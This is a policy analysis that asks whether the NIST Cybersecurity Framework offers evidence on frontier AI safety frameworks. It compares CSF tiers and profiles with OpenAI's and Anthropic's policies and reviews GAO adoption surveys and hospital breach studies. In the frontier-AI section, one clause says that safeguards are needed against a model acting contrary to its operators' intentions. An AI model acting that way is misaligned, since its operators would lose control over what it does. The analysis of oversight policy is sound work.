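# Do voluntary risk frameworks change how frontier AI developers manage risk? Evidence from the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

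## What profiles and tiers are in cybersecurity and in frontier AI

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risk of computer attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the US Department of Commerce, first issued it in 2014 for the operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure, and revised it in 2018 and 2024. Companies and public bodies in many other sectors now use it. An organisation that uses it writes down which security outcomes it achieves today and which it wants to achieve. It may also place itself on one of four tiers, based on how rigorously it manages the risk.

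Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have since written similar documents, called frontier safety frameworks. Each is a published policy on how the developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research group on AI policy, counts eleven other companies that have followed. These policies are new, and the worst harms they address have not happened. The CSF has a record of more than a decade, so it is a natural place to look for evidence on whether a company's own risk document changes what the company does. How far that evidence applies to AI depends on what the two kinds of document contain.

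### The Cybersecurity Framework

President Barack Obama commissioned the CSF in *Executive Order 13636* (2013) and gave NIST a year to produce a final text. The framework had to be flexible and cost-effective, build on existing voluntary standards as far as possible, and include guidance on measuring how well an organisation carries it out. The Department of Homeland Security was to set up a voluntary programme to support adoption, and the agencies responsible for each sector were to report every year on how far the most critical operators took part. The CSF has stayed voluntary for private firms, although NIST's current FAQ notes that some companies require it within their supply chains and that a 2017 executive order made it mandatory for federal agencies.

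The heart of the framework is a list of outcomes called the core. In the current version, *The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0*, NIST (2024) lists 106 of them, in 22 categories under six functions. Govern covers strategy, roles, policy and oversight. Identify covers knowing what equipment, data and suppliers the organisation has and what threatens them; Protect covers the safeguards, from passwords to backups. Detect is about noticing attacks, Respond about acting on them, and Recover about getting systems running again. (Govern was new in 2024. The earlier versions had the other five.)

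Each outcome is a result, such as having an up-to-date inventory of hardware, and NIST lets each organization decide how to achieve it. One firm might protect its backups with a second data centre and another with a locked cupboard. NIST says the core is "not a checklist of actions to perform".

An organisation's current profile lists the cybersecurity outcomes it achieves now, and its target profile lists those it wants to achieve. NIST's definition of a current profile also includes outcomes the organisation is "attempting to achieve", so the profile can list unfinished work alongside finished work. NIST suggests five steps: settle the scope, gather policies and other information, write the two profiles, compare them and draw up an action plan, then carry out the plan and update the profiles. An organisation can write as many profiles as it likes, perhaps one for its financial systems alone,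 and it can start from a community profile, which is a baseline shared by a group of organisations. NIST observes that organisations generally do not share their profiles publicly.

NIST numbers the tiers from 1 to 4 and calls them Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. At Tier 1, an organisation handles risk case by case, sets priorities without formal objectives, and is mostly unaware of the risks its suppliers bring. At Tier 2, the organisation is more aware of risk, and managers approve security practices and use risk to set priorities. However, it has no organisation-wide approach, and it knows about supplier risk but doesn't act on it consistently.

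At Tier 3, an organisation has formal policies, consistently carries them out as intended, reviews them, and writes security requirements into its agreements with suppliers. At Tier 4, it also adjusts its practices in response to past incidents and predictive signs, monitors supplier risk in near real time, and bases its budget on current and expected risks. Its executives weigh cyber risk alongside financial risk.

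The tier descriptions cover how an organisation manages risk, not whether attackers get in. A Tier 4 organisation can suffer a breach while a Tier 1 organisation goes untouched for years. NIST does not check which tier an organisation claims, certifies nobody, and has no plans for a programme to assess conformity. In its *Quick-Start Guide for Using the CSF Tiers*, NIST (2024) explains that an organisation's leadership generally selects the tier, and that the organisation may customise NIST's tier descriptions or write new ones.

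NIST does not intend the four tiers as maturity levels that every organisation should climb. NIST's early *Cybersecurity Framework Frequently Asked Questions* calls them "not intended to be maturity levels", and the second version of the CSF, NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2018), says more directly that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels." Under the 2018 text, an organisation succeeds by achieving the outcomes in its target profile, whatever its tier, and should move up a tier only where the reduction in risk justifies the cost. NIST also warned there that the phrase "compliance with the Framework" can confuse, because organisations use the CSF in such different ways.

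Still, readers can understandably see the tiers as a ladder. In the same sentence where NIST denies that they are one, it encourages Tier 1 organisations to consider moving to Tier 2 or higher, and the 2024 version omits the denial. According to Packt's *Tiers*, a passage in a practitioners' handbook, auditing firms tend to rank organisations against the CSF using Capability Maturity Model Integration, a separate scale with five levels. This produces a maturity score, which rates how developed an organisation's practices are. Organisations often score themselves. A study that relates such scores to breaches therefore tests the added scale and the scorer's judgment as well as the framework.

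### One firm, one outcome

Suppose a manufacturer with several plants works on one outcome from the core: "Configuration management practices are established and applied." Configuration management means keeping computers on known, approved settings and controlling any change to them. The details come from a sample entry in NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Creating and Using Organizational Profiles* (2024).

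The manufacturer last updated its written policy in October 2022. Its chief information officer has set standard settings for the most widely used systems, but nobody enforces them consistently, and some systems have no standard settings at all. Staff do not always follow the procedure for approving changes, so an unauthorised change might go unnoticed. The manufacturer records this in its current profile and rates itself 3 out of 5.

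In the target profile, the organization marks the outcome as a high priority and describes what it wants to achieve. Every division will have a configuration plan, and every system will get its approved settings before it goes into use. Software will monitor for unexpected changes and raise a ticket for each one, and designated people will approve or reject each request.

Some systems lack standards, enforcement is patchy, and continuous monitoring is missing. The firm enters each of these gaps in an action plan, with an owner, a deadline and the money or staff required.

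NIST advises choosing a tier for a whole function or category, since a tier for a single outcome gives a poorer picture, and using that choice to guide the profiles. Suppose the firm's leaders want Tier 3 for the Protect function. The firm's current handling of configuration resembles Tier 2, because managers have approved a practice that parts of the firm do not follow, and its target resembles Tier 3. The rating of 3 out of 5 is unrelated to Tier 3. NIST would equally accept percentages or traffic-light colours, and a stricter manager might have rated the same servers 2.

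To check that rating, an auditor would have to examine the servers, because the policy document would look the same whether or not the staff followed it.

### A frontier safety framework

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework. The text dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026 but was still applying the 2025 text in September.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI tracks three main areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as capability that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical as capability that could create unprecedented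 new ones.

OpenAI runs evaluations to test what a model can do. Its staff describe the results in a Capabilities Report and the protections in a Safeguards Report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 text, notes that the framework does not go into detail about the evaluations.

The consequences of reaching a threshold are clearer, at least for High. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a Critical model, this duty begins during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. On the commentary's reading, a High rating in biology and chemistry requires security controls against theft of the model and, once outsiders can use it, safeguards against misuse. A High rating in cybersecurity requires both and probably, when OpenAI uses the model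 on a large scale internally, safeguards against the model acting contrary to its operators' intentions. A High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. The 2025 text did not yet specify the responses to a Critical rating.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient. It makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

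OpenAI followed this sequence with a model called Astra. In August 2026, the company determined that the unreleased model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating required stronger safeguards. OpenAI recalled preparing in much the same way for the lower High threshold in June 2025, when its models were approaching that level in biology and it laid out plans for more testing, added security controls and work with outside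 experts.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

This corresponds fairly well to the manufacturer example. The two reports serve as the current profile, the safeguards that a threshold requires are the target, and any missing safeguards are the gap to close before release.

In both cases, the organisation also writes its own target and grades itself against it. Grading an AI model takes judgment, just as grading cybersecurity does. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) conceded in the public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy that ruling this out took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

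The manufacturer can revise its profile whenever it likes, and an AI developer can do the same with its policy. Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The ninth is version 3.4 (2026). In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the new wording better matched the threat it had in mind. Such revisions aren't necessarily attempts to evade a limit. A month earlier, Anthropic had clarified its threshold for AI research because readers could not tell whether a doubling of progress meant overall AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. OpenAI gave its own reason for change in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which says that coming models call for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".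 That may well be right, but a limit constrains a company less if the company can change it. Some laws now refer to these policies, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit those laws.

Unlike a CSF tier, which describes how an organisation manages risk, a frontier threshold usually describes what a model can do, and so which safeguards its developer must have in place. An organisation that rises to Tier 4 has improved its risk management, while a model that reaches Critical has become more dangerous. Astra's rating therefore doesn't measure how well OpenAI manages risk. The closest equivalent to a CSF tier in frontier AI is probably the overall score that some outside groups give a developer's framework. Anthropic's policy has also moved somewhat closer to the cybersecurity model. Since February 2026 it has involved a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published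 list of safety goals that looks much like a target profile.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first issued in 2023, has a core and profiles but no tiers. Its Privacy Framework, by contrast, has all three parts of the CSF.

Because the scales measure different things, they also create different incentives to misreport. A firm that wants to impress customers has a reason to overrate its security, while a developer in a hurry has a reason to underrate its model's capabilities, because a lower rating means fewer safeguards and an earlier release. The developer also has a reason to overrate the safeguards it does have. Evidence about inflated security scores therefore applies most directly to the safeguards half of a frontier framework. In the capability half, the problem to look for is weak testing, since a test that fails to bring out what a model can do will underrate it.

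NIST wrote the CSF's outcomes after years of public workshops and comments, and thousands of organisations can use them to describe themselves in the same vocabulary. Each frontier developer writes its own categories as well as its commitments under them. OpenAI, for example, chose which dangers to track, the level at which each one counts and how to respond, and its High level does not apply to Anthropic's models. Developers partly make up for this by publishing their frameworks, whereas most CSF profiles stay internal.

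Finally, the two fields differ in who suffers from a failure. A company that neglects its cybersecurity bears part of the damage itself, and the 2018 text appeals to this self-interest by pointing out that cyber risk can drive up costs and hurt revenue. If someone used an AI model to help start an epidemic, nearly all of the victims would be strangers to the developer. Voluntary schemes rely on self-interest, which is weaker in frontier AI. So if the CSF turned out to have changed little, that would be a bad sign for frontier frameworks, but a good result would be weaker evidence in their favour.

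### Adoption, practice and harm

Asking whether a framework works means asking whether organisations adopted it, whether they then did anything differently, and whether less harm followed. The evidence on these three questions differs a great deal.

For the manufacturer, adoption means that the profile exists. A change in practice would be, say, a rise from 60 to 95 per cent in the share of its servers on approved settings, and a reduction in harm would be fewer or less costly intrusions. For OpenAI, adoption is the published policy, practice is whether an evaluation ever delayed or altered a release, and harm is the severe damage that people do with its models or that the models do themselves. None of these steps guarantees the next. An organisation may take up a practice for appearance or legitimacy and never build it into daily work, which researchers call symbolic adoption. A real change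 in practice can also fail to reduce harm, for example if the manufacturer fixes its server settings but attackers were coming in through stolen passwords.

Adoption is by far the easiest thing to count, and the official arrangements reflect this. Obama's order called for yearly reports on participation, but NIST leaves measuring the CSF's effectiveness to each organisation's discretion.

Measuring the framework's effect requires more than a count or a trend. It requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the framework, for adoption as much as for harm. A firm that already followed ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, can describe its existing controls in the CSF's terms and be counted as a user without having decided anything new. Changes in practice can also have other causes. The manufacturer might have fixed its servers because its insurer insisted,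 or because ransomware had just shut down a competitor. Firms that volunteer for a security framework are also likely to have taken security seriously beforehand, so they will look better than the rest even if the framework did nothing for them.

This can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 per cent of adopting firms suffer a breach in the year before they adopt and 7 per cent in the year after. Among similar firms that never adopt, the rate falls from 14 to 11 per cent over the same period. Adopters have the lower rate in both years, and their rate fell by nearly a third. But both groups' rates fell by three points, and if the adopters' rate would have fallen that much anyway, the framework had no effect on it. Recorded breaches can also rise when security improves, because a firm with good detection finds intrusions that a careless firm never notices.

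The comparison is even harder in frontier AI. GovAI counts a dozen companies with frameworks, and there is no obvious set of similar companies without them. Public pressure and new laws also reach most of these companies at about the same time. The harms are rare, so a period without one is nearly worthless as evidence. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2 per cent a year without frameworks and 1 per cent with them, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82 per cent without frameworks and 90 per cent with them. Ten such years would therefore barely help distinguish a framework that halved the risk from one that did nothing. For now, most of the evidence has to come from what developers do in practice, especially when their own policies call for a significant sacrifice.

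## Surveys and government counts of who uses the Cybersecurity Framework

Nobody knows how many organisations use the CSF. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress, has made the most sustained attempt to find out. A 2014 law required GAO to review the framework repeatedly, and GAO published reports in 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2022, all under the main title *Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as energy, water and financial services, and nine lead agencies oversee them. GAO mostly asked these agencies what they knew instead of counting users itself.

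### The early reviews

GAO's December 2015 report, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, examined how NIST had written the framework and how agencies were promoting it. Of the 251 people who answered a survey question about their chances to comment during the drafting, 186 were satisfied or very satisfied. The question did not measure whether anyone went on to use the framework. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was running a programme to encourage adoption but had no measure of whether it worked, so GAO recommended that DHS develop one. DHS responded with a survey asking people who attended its 2017 webinars how useful and relevant the sessions were. GAO accepted this, although such ratings do not show whether attendees changed anything afterwards.

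GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) drew on interviews with officials from all 16 sectors. It found that 12 sectors had guidance on using the framework, but no lead agency had measured whether anyone followed the framework.

Part of the trouble was that "adoption" had no agreed meaning. GAO reported that NIST had decided not to define it, partly because people who helped draft the framework did not want it to look like regulation. NIST also thought a definition would make the framework harder to adapt. NIST officials said some organisations had reported adopting the framework in as little as six hours. A firm can therefore truthfully tell a survey that it has adopted the framework whether it spent an afternoon on it or plans its security budget around it.

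The outside surveys that GAO collected found very different rates of adoption. In 2017 a healthcare trade association surveyed 126 security professionals among its members, and 62 per cent said their organisations used the framework. A security company that GAO does not name surveyed 338 professionals in 2016 and found adoption no higher than 19 per cent in any sector. GAO warned that none of these figures could be taken to represent a whole sector, because the samples were small, not random, or drawn from an unknown population.

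The most useful of these surveys is probably a small one by the oil and gas industry's coordinating council in 2015. About two-thirds of the 53 companies surveyed used the framework "in some manner", but only about one-third had integrated it into their corporate security programme, so the share of users halves under a slightly stricter definition of use.

The usual remedy for a biased sample is to choose respondents at random. In a pilot for a larger survey, researchers from Harvard and three other universities contacted 100 randomly chosen publicly traded companies and received one reply. The researchers said that companies saw risks in taking part and did not want to invite regulation.

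### Twelve users and what they gained

For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), auditors interviewed 12 organisations about the framework. They picked six high-risk sectors, asked industry bodies for lists of organisations that used it, and randomly selected one large and one smaller organisation from each sector's list. All 12 used the framework, which was inevitable because the lists included only users.

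Six organisations used all parts of the CSF and six used some. Two of the partial users counted themselves as users because they followed ISO 27001, which overlaps with the CSF.

GAO also asked the 12 organisations how much the framework had improved their security. Four reported great improvement, six some and two little. "Great" meant a significant impact, such as extra funding or a reduction in risk, that the organisation would not have had without the framework. "Some" covered benefits that the organisation could have achieved anyway. So only four of the 12 credited the framework with making a large difference of its own, and all 12 were known users whom industry bodies had put forward.

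One of the four said that writing down its current and target states helped it identify risks and set common policies across the organisation. The framework's shared vocabulary also made it easier to discuss security spending internally, and the organisation's security budget went up. An organisation that reported some improvement valued the assurance that it had covered the critical areas, but said it would otherwise have used a different framework. One that reported little improvement already had a robust process built on international standards.

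GAO plausibly describes how a voluntary framework can help, mainly by giving security staff a way to explain gaps to the people who control budgets. But its account is based on 12 interviews, and it did not test the organisations' defences.

### What the agencies had measured by 2022

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) found that lead agencies had determined how widely the framework had been adopted in three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, begun to do so in four and taken no steps in nine. The three completed determinations are less solid than this count suggests.

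The Pentagon found that about 95 per cent of defence contracts, excluding purchases of off-the-shelf products, had a clause requiring the contractor to meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. The Pentagon had matched that list to the CSF, so GAO accepted the figure as a measure of adoption. But the clause shows only what contractors promised to do, and they had to make that promise to get the contract.

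In the government facilities sector, the evidence was a set of risk reports from federal agencies, which are required to use the CSF. Water was therefore the only one of the three sectors where organisations could choose whether to use it. Even with the mandate, a 2018 review rated 71 of 96 federal agencies at risk or high risk.

The four sectors that had taken first steps were information technology, energy, transport, and food and agriculture. DHS surveyed small and medium-sized IT businesses in late 2019, and 63 of the 100 that replied used the framework, alone or alongside others. If DHS had drawn those 100 at random and all had answered, the margin of error would have been about ten percentage points either way. The businesses that did not answer add more uncertainty. If, for illustration, 1,000 businesses had seen the survey, the share using the framework could be anywhere from 6 per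 cent, if none of those that did not answer used it, to 96 per cent, if all of them did. Many respondents also said they belonged to other sectors that DHS is responsible for, but no sector had more than 40 of them, and each sector contains thousands of businesses.

The Department of Energy sent a poll to 145 experts at 77 companies. Of those who responded, 59 per cent said they implemented both the CSF and the department's own Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, and another 12 per cent said they implemented the CSF alone. The combined 71 per cent is a share of experts rather than companies, so a company with several experts could be counted several times. Of the 57 people who answered questions about using the framework, only 12 reported improvements in basic security practices, 11 in risk management and seven in responding to incidents.

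The department also tracked downloads of the toolkit for its maturity model, which overlaps with the CSF. By May 2021, 1,940 organisations had downloaded it. GAO objected that a download may not lead to adoption. The same objection applies to the 1.6 million CSF downloads that NIST reported by October 2021, since students and consultants can download the framework too.

The lead agencies for food and agriculture wrote to about 350 representatives of the sector but got too few answers to use. The Department of Transportation received 857 responses to a voluntary survey.

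The Treasury, which is responsible for the financial services sector, had not tried to measure use of the CSF there. Its officials said they had no authority to compel firms to answer, and in 2020 they had pointed out that the sector contains about 800,000 organisations. The transport survey shows that an agency can get answers without such authority, although it provided no information about the firms that did not respond. Treasury officials also said that financial firms concentrate on what their regulators require and were unlikely to implement the CSF unless regulators demanded it. If so, low use of the CSF in banking might be a poor indicator of how secure banks are.

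### The water utilities

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the lead agency for water, produced the most informative result in the four reviews. It offered utilities voluntary technical assessments based on the CSF, along with assistance and an action plan. By October 2021, 146 utilities had completed an initial assessment and two follow-ups. They reported carrying out 38 per cent of the framework's activities at the start and 50 per cent at the end.

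GAO describes this rise of 12 percentage points, from a starting level of 38 per cent, as an increase of about 32 per cent. After three assessments, these utilities were still missing half of the activities. Even so, EPA followed the same organisations over time and asked about particular practices, such as staff training, which cannot be learned from download counts.

The cause of the rise is much harder to establish. The 146 utilities volunteered from a pool of 264 and may have been planning to improve anyway. Any utility that lost interest partway through would also have dropped out of the results. The utilities reported the figures themselves, and after the first round they knew what the assessors would ask, so some of the gain may have come from better answers.

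Some of the improvement may also have come from the assessors' help, since they went through the framework with the utilities, wrote a plan and checked on progress. A utility that only downloads the CSF gets none of this help, and an assessor using a different standard might have achieved just as much. Congress also passed a water infrastructure law with cybersecurity provisions in 2018, which may have led utilities to improve. EPA attributed the improvements only "in part" to the framework.

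EPA could have separated some of these causes by assessing the volunteers in random order. If utilities that had waited until 2021 for their first assessment already scored close to 50 per cent, the sector would have been improving without the programme. If they still scored about 38 per cent, the programme would account for most of the improvement, though not in a way that separated the framework's effect from the assessors'. For frontier AI, the result supports repeated visits by outsiders more than it supports a policy that a developer writes and applies alone.

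### Where GAO's recommendations stand

In 2018 GAO recommended that the nine lead agencies find ways to measure adoption, and in 2020 it recommended that they also collect and report improvements. The agencies have largely done so, at least formally. GAO now lists eight of the nine 2018 recommendations as implemented, with the Treasury's still open in April 2026. It made ten recommendations in 2020, including one to NIST, and lists eight as implemented. The Department of Energy had partly addressed its recommendation by June 2026, and the Treasury's was open.

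GAO can mark a recommendation as implemented even if the agency never found out how widely the framework is used. The Department of Agriculture sent out several requests for information and consulted its sector. In January 2025 it concluded that the extent of adoption was unknown, because organisations had little information and were unwilling to share it. GAO closed the recommendation because the department now understood the limits of its data. That may be fair, since the department cannot force anyone to reply.

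Other agencies did produce numbers. The Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2023 that hospitals answering a survey had adopted 70.7 per cent of the CSF. This figure measures how much of the framework those hospitals had in place, not the share of hospitals that use it. The Pentagon reported an average improvement of 42 per cent among defence firms that went through its security review more than once, but this figure has much the same weaknesses as the water result.

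In 2022 DHS published a set of performance goals, each matched to a practice in the CSF, and then looked at organisations enrolled in its vulnerability scanning service. Between April 2022 and June 2023, the average number of known exploited vulnerabilities on their networks fell. Scans are better evidence than a questionnaire because they don't depend on what a firm chooses to report. But the service finds these vulnerabilities, so the scans themselves may explain the fall.

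GAO's status notes contain no sector-wide count of CSF users from 2025 or 2026. In June 2026, GAO told the Treasury Secretary in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) that the cybersecurity plan for financial services was out of date and did not identify ways to measure progress.

### From voluntary measures to binding rules

Eight of the nine lead agencies told GAO for the 2022 review that they couldn't get useful information about improvements because the framework was voluntary. By then the government had stopped relying on voluntary measures for pipelines. On 7 May 2021, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel mainly to the south-eastern United States, and regional fuel shortages followed. The Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, issued a binding directive for critical pipelines later that month and another in July.

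GAO reports that the directives together require pipeline operators to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government, test their existing practices, prepare contingency plans and put protections in place. Much of this overlaps with the CSF, but pipeline operators can no longer leave it out of their target profiles. In December 2021, TSA imposed similar requirements on freight and passenger railways, which must report incidents within 24 hours.

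The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 credited voluntary approaches with meaningful improvements but concluded that, without mandatory requirements, results had been inadequate and inconsistent. It called for new regulation that would build on existing frameworks, including the CSF. The conclusion was a policy judgment made with very little sector-wide data, so it shows that officials were no longer willing to depend on voluntary adoption for essential services, not that the CSF had failed.

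GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counts 117 binding federal regulations with cybersecurity requirements for private firms, issued by 37 agencies across nine sectors, though cybersecurity is a minor part of many of them. Only 25 of the 117 require firms to report reviews, audits or assessments to a federal agency, so the government may not get regular information about a firm's security even under a mandatory rule. A national strategy in March 2026 made it a priority to harmonise these rules and make them less burdensome to follow, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a news summary of GAO's findings.

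## Statistical studies of security programmes and breaches

Researchers and insurers have studied whether security programmes prevent breaches by matching records of organisations' safeguards to records of breaches, insurance claims or premiums. Counting a programme's users cannot answer this question. Much of the academic work covers American hospitals, which must protect patient data by law and whose technology is tracked in detail by a commercial database.

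Very little of this evidence is causal. None of the researchers assigned security programmes at random, and only one team compared matched groups of hospitals before and after a programme began. The other teams either report correlations or rely on strong assumptions to infer causation.

### Breaches that nobody notices

Most of these studies count only breaches that somebody noticed and reported, which can hide the benefit of a good programme. Suppose 1,000 firms have no security programme and another 1,000 similar firms have one.

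| | Without a programme | With a programme |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that suffer a breach | 100 (10 per cent) | 50 (5 per cent) |
| Share of breaches that firms notice | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Breaches on record | 40 | 40 |

If a security programme cut the number of breaches in a group of firms from 100 to 50 but raised the share they noticed from 40 to 80 per cent, the group would report 40 breaches with or without the programme. A researcher who saw only the reports would conclude that the programme does nothing. If it raised the share noticed to 90 per cent, the group using it would report 45 breaches and appear less secure than a similar group without it.

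Security programmes usually try to improve detection, which can increase the number of breaches an organisation reports. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), a study of hospitals by Angst, Block and colleagues, cites an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. If that is right, a hospital that finds two in ten will report twice as many breaches as an equally secure hospital that finds one in ten. This problem is smaller for ransomware than for covert data theft, because ransomware attackers reveal themselves to demand payment.

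### Symbolic and substantive adopters

Angst and colleagues wanted to explain why breaches kept increasing while hospitals spent more on security. They suspected that some adoption was symbolic, meaning that a hospital might buy a security system to satisfy regulators but never train its staff or connect the system to the rest of its technology. Substantive adopters, by contrast, build the technology into their daily work.

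The researchers followed hospitals from 2005 to 2013, starting with 3,998 and ending with 5,882, about 80 per cent of all US hospitals. They measured security investment by counting how many of about ten technologies a hospital had, from antivirus software and firewalls to encryption and iris scanners. Each technology counted equally, whatever it cost and however widely the hospital used it. The average hospital had one in 2005 and between four and five in 2012.

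Angst and colleagues found 938 breaches, mostly on a public list kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, but they counted some incidents more than once. When a hospital chain suffered a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share an electronic index of patients with the rest of their chain. This rule probably explains why they found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while two other researchers using the same databases found 234. It may also explain why the yearly total jumped from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 in 2007.

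No database records whether a hospital adopted its technology symbolically, and the researchers did not inspect any hospitals. They used a growth mixture model, a statistical method for finding hidden groups whose members change in different ways over time. They assumed two groups, each with its own path of risk:

log-odds of a breach = a + b × (years since 2005)

The odds are the chance of a breach divided by the chance of none. In each group, *a* sets the risk in 2005 and *b* sets how fast it grows, and both can vary with the number of security technologies a hospital has. The researchers used the breach records to estimate each group's risk over time and the probability that each hospital belonged to each group. The risk climbed steeply in one group, which they called symbolic adopters, and levelled off after 2006 in the other, which they called substantive adopters.

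The researchers looked only after this at which of the hospitals' institutional traits predicted group membership. Hospitals in the symbolic group were more likely to be for-profit, religious, older and smaller, to belong to smaller chains, and to be slow to adopt new technology. The researchers had predicted all six traits from theories about how organisations seek legitimacy. They had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, but these were more likely to be in the substantive group.

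Six correct predictions out of seven give the labels some support. But the breach records defined the groups, so symbolic adopters had more breaches over time partly by construction. A hospital whose staff took security seriously could still be placed in the symbolic group because its computers were old or because attackers targeted its parent company. The for-profit result calls for particular caution. The reported coefficient implies that being for-profit multiplied a hospital's odds of being in the symbolic group by about 80 (95 per cent confidence interval from about 6 to over 1,000). Breaches at a few for-profit chains, with each breach counted once per hospital, might produce such a figure.

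The symbolic group was probably also small. In the model, its yearly risk of a breach was 38 percentage points higher than the other group's by 2013. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals had a recorded breach that year, so if the model fits the data, the symbolic group made up at most about 5 per cent of hospitals. The study therefore doesn't suggest that most hospitals adopt security for show.

The researchers expected security technology to reduce breaches, at least among substantive adopters, but they found no reduction among either substantive or symbolic adopters. Across all hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40 per cent higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the association may have grown slightly over time. Among symbolic adopters, there was no clear association at first, but one developed over the years. Among substantive adopters, each additional technology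 was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds in 2005, with no statistically significant change in the association afterwards.

Breaches stayed level in the substantive group while becoming more common overall, which Angst and colleagues interpret as evidence that well-integrated security prevents things from getting worse. This may be true, but their coefficients do not show that the technology itself worked better for substantive adopters. The groups clearly differed in how often they had breaches, but it is much less clear that they differed in how much they gained from their technology. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that by 2013 each additional technology was associated with about 43 per cent higher odds of a breach among symbolic adopters and about 72 per cent higher odds among substantive ones.

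The researchers suggest that more security went with more breaches because hackers may be drawn to hospitals that advertise their defences. Better detection is at least as plausible an explanation, since the technologies studied included intrusion detection systems. The researchers also checked whether hospitals were buying security after a breach, by relating each year's technology to breaches in later years, and the reverse. The results hardly changed.

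### Before and after attestation

The best-designed of the hospital studies is about a federal scheme that offered hospitals financial incentives to adopt electronic health records. Hospitals attested that they met "meaningful use" standards, which were also meant to protect patient data. Like a CSF profile, an attestation is an organisation's own statement about its practices, but these attestations could earn hospitals money.

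Researchers compared hospitals that attested with similar hospitals that did not. They used each hospital's recorded traits to estimate how likely it was to attest, and paired hospitals with similar estimates, a method called propensity score matching. They then compared how breaches changed over time in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, which accounts for trends that affected both.

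The results depended on the kind of breach. Hospitals that attested to the first stage of the standards had fewer external breaches in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Their accidental internal breaches, caused by staff mistakes, rose at first but fell in the longer run. The researchers found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

The early rise in accidents could be real, since staff who are new to an electronic system make mistakes with it. Alternatively, accidents may have become easier to detect because electronic records made it easier to see who had opened a patient's file. A study that stopped after the first year would have missed the eventual improvement.

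Matching can only account for traits that the researchers recorded. If hospitals tended to attest just after hiring a capable head of security, the estimated effect of attestation would include the effect of that person's work. Matching also can't easily separate the effect of attestation from that of the new record system that came with it. The financial incentive is another reason for caution in applying the result to the CSF, which offers no payment for improvement.

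### Who benefits from compliance

Whether a hospital gains from following rules may depend on how good its security already is. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, grouped 243 hospitals by operational maturity, meaning how developed their working security practices were. They looked at breaches and "perceived compliance", which is a judgment about whether a hospital meets the rules, not an inspector's finding.

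Compliance might prevent breaches, but a breach might also lead a hospital to conclude that it was less compliant than it had thought. A simple correlation would mix the two effects. Kwon and Johnson therefore used simultaneous equations to estimate the effect in each direction. The method works only if they correctly specified which other factors influence compliance and which influence breaches, and the data cannot fully confirm this.

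In the immature hospitals, compliance significantly improved actual security, while breaches had no effect on compliance. In the mature hospitals, breaches lowered compliance, but compliance had no effect on security. Kwon and Johnson infer that mature hospitals care more about security itself, and immature ones more about complying with the rules.

This makes sense because a hospital that has never listed its computers learns something when a rule requires it to, while one that has monitored its network for years may gain only paperwork. Similarly, in GAO's interviews with CSF users, an organisation that already had its own robust process reported little improvement from the framework. Something similar may be true of frontier AI developers, though a dozen companies are too few to test it statistically.

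This finding can be reconciled with that of Angst and colleagues, who found that breach records worsened at smaller and less innovative hospitals. They counted security products, while compliance with healthcare rules also involves administrative safeguards. An inexperienced hospital might well benefit from being told what to do, even if it would gain little from more software.

### Evidence on the CSF

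None of the hospital studies tests the CSF. Many other studies examine the framework, but most do not measure breaches. *Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework* (Salas-Riega, Riega-Virú and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 54 articles and reported a consensus that the framework reduces cyberattacks. However, the figures it offers as robust evidence are increases of 40 to 55.6 per cent in the cybersecurity maturity of small firms and other organisations in Peru, and the higher figure comes from a single organisation.

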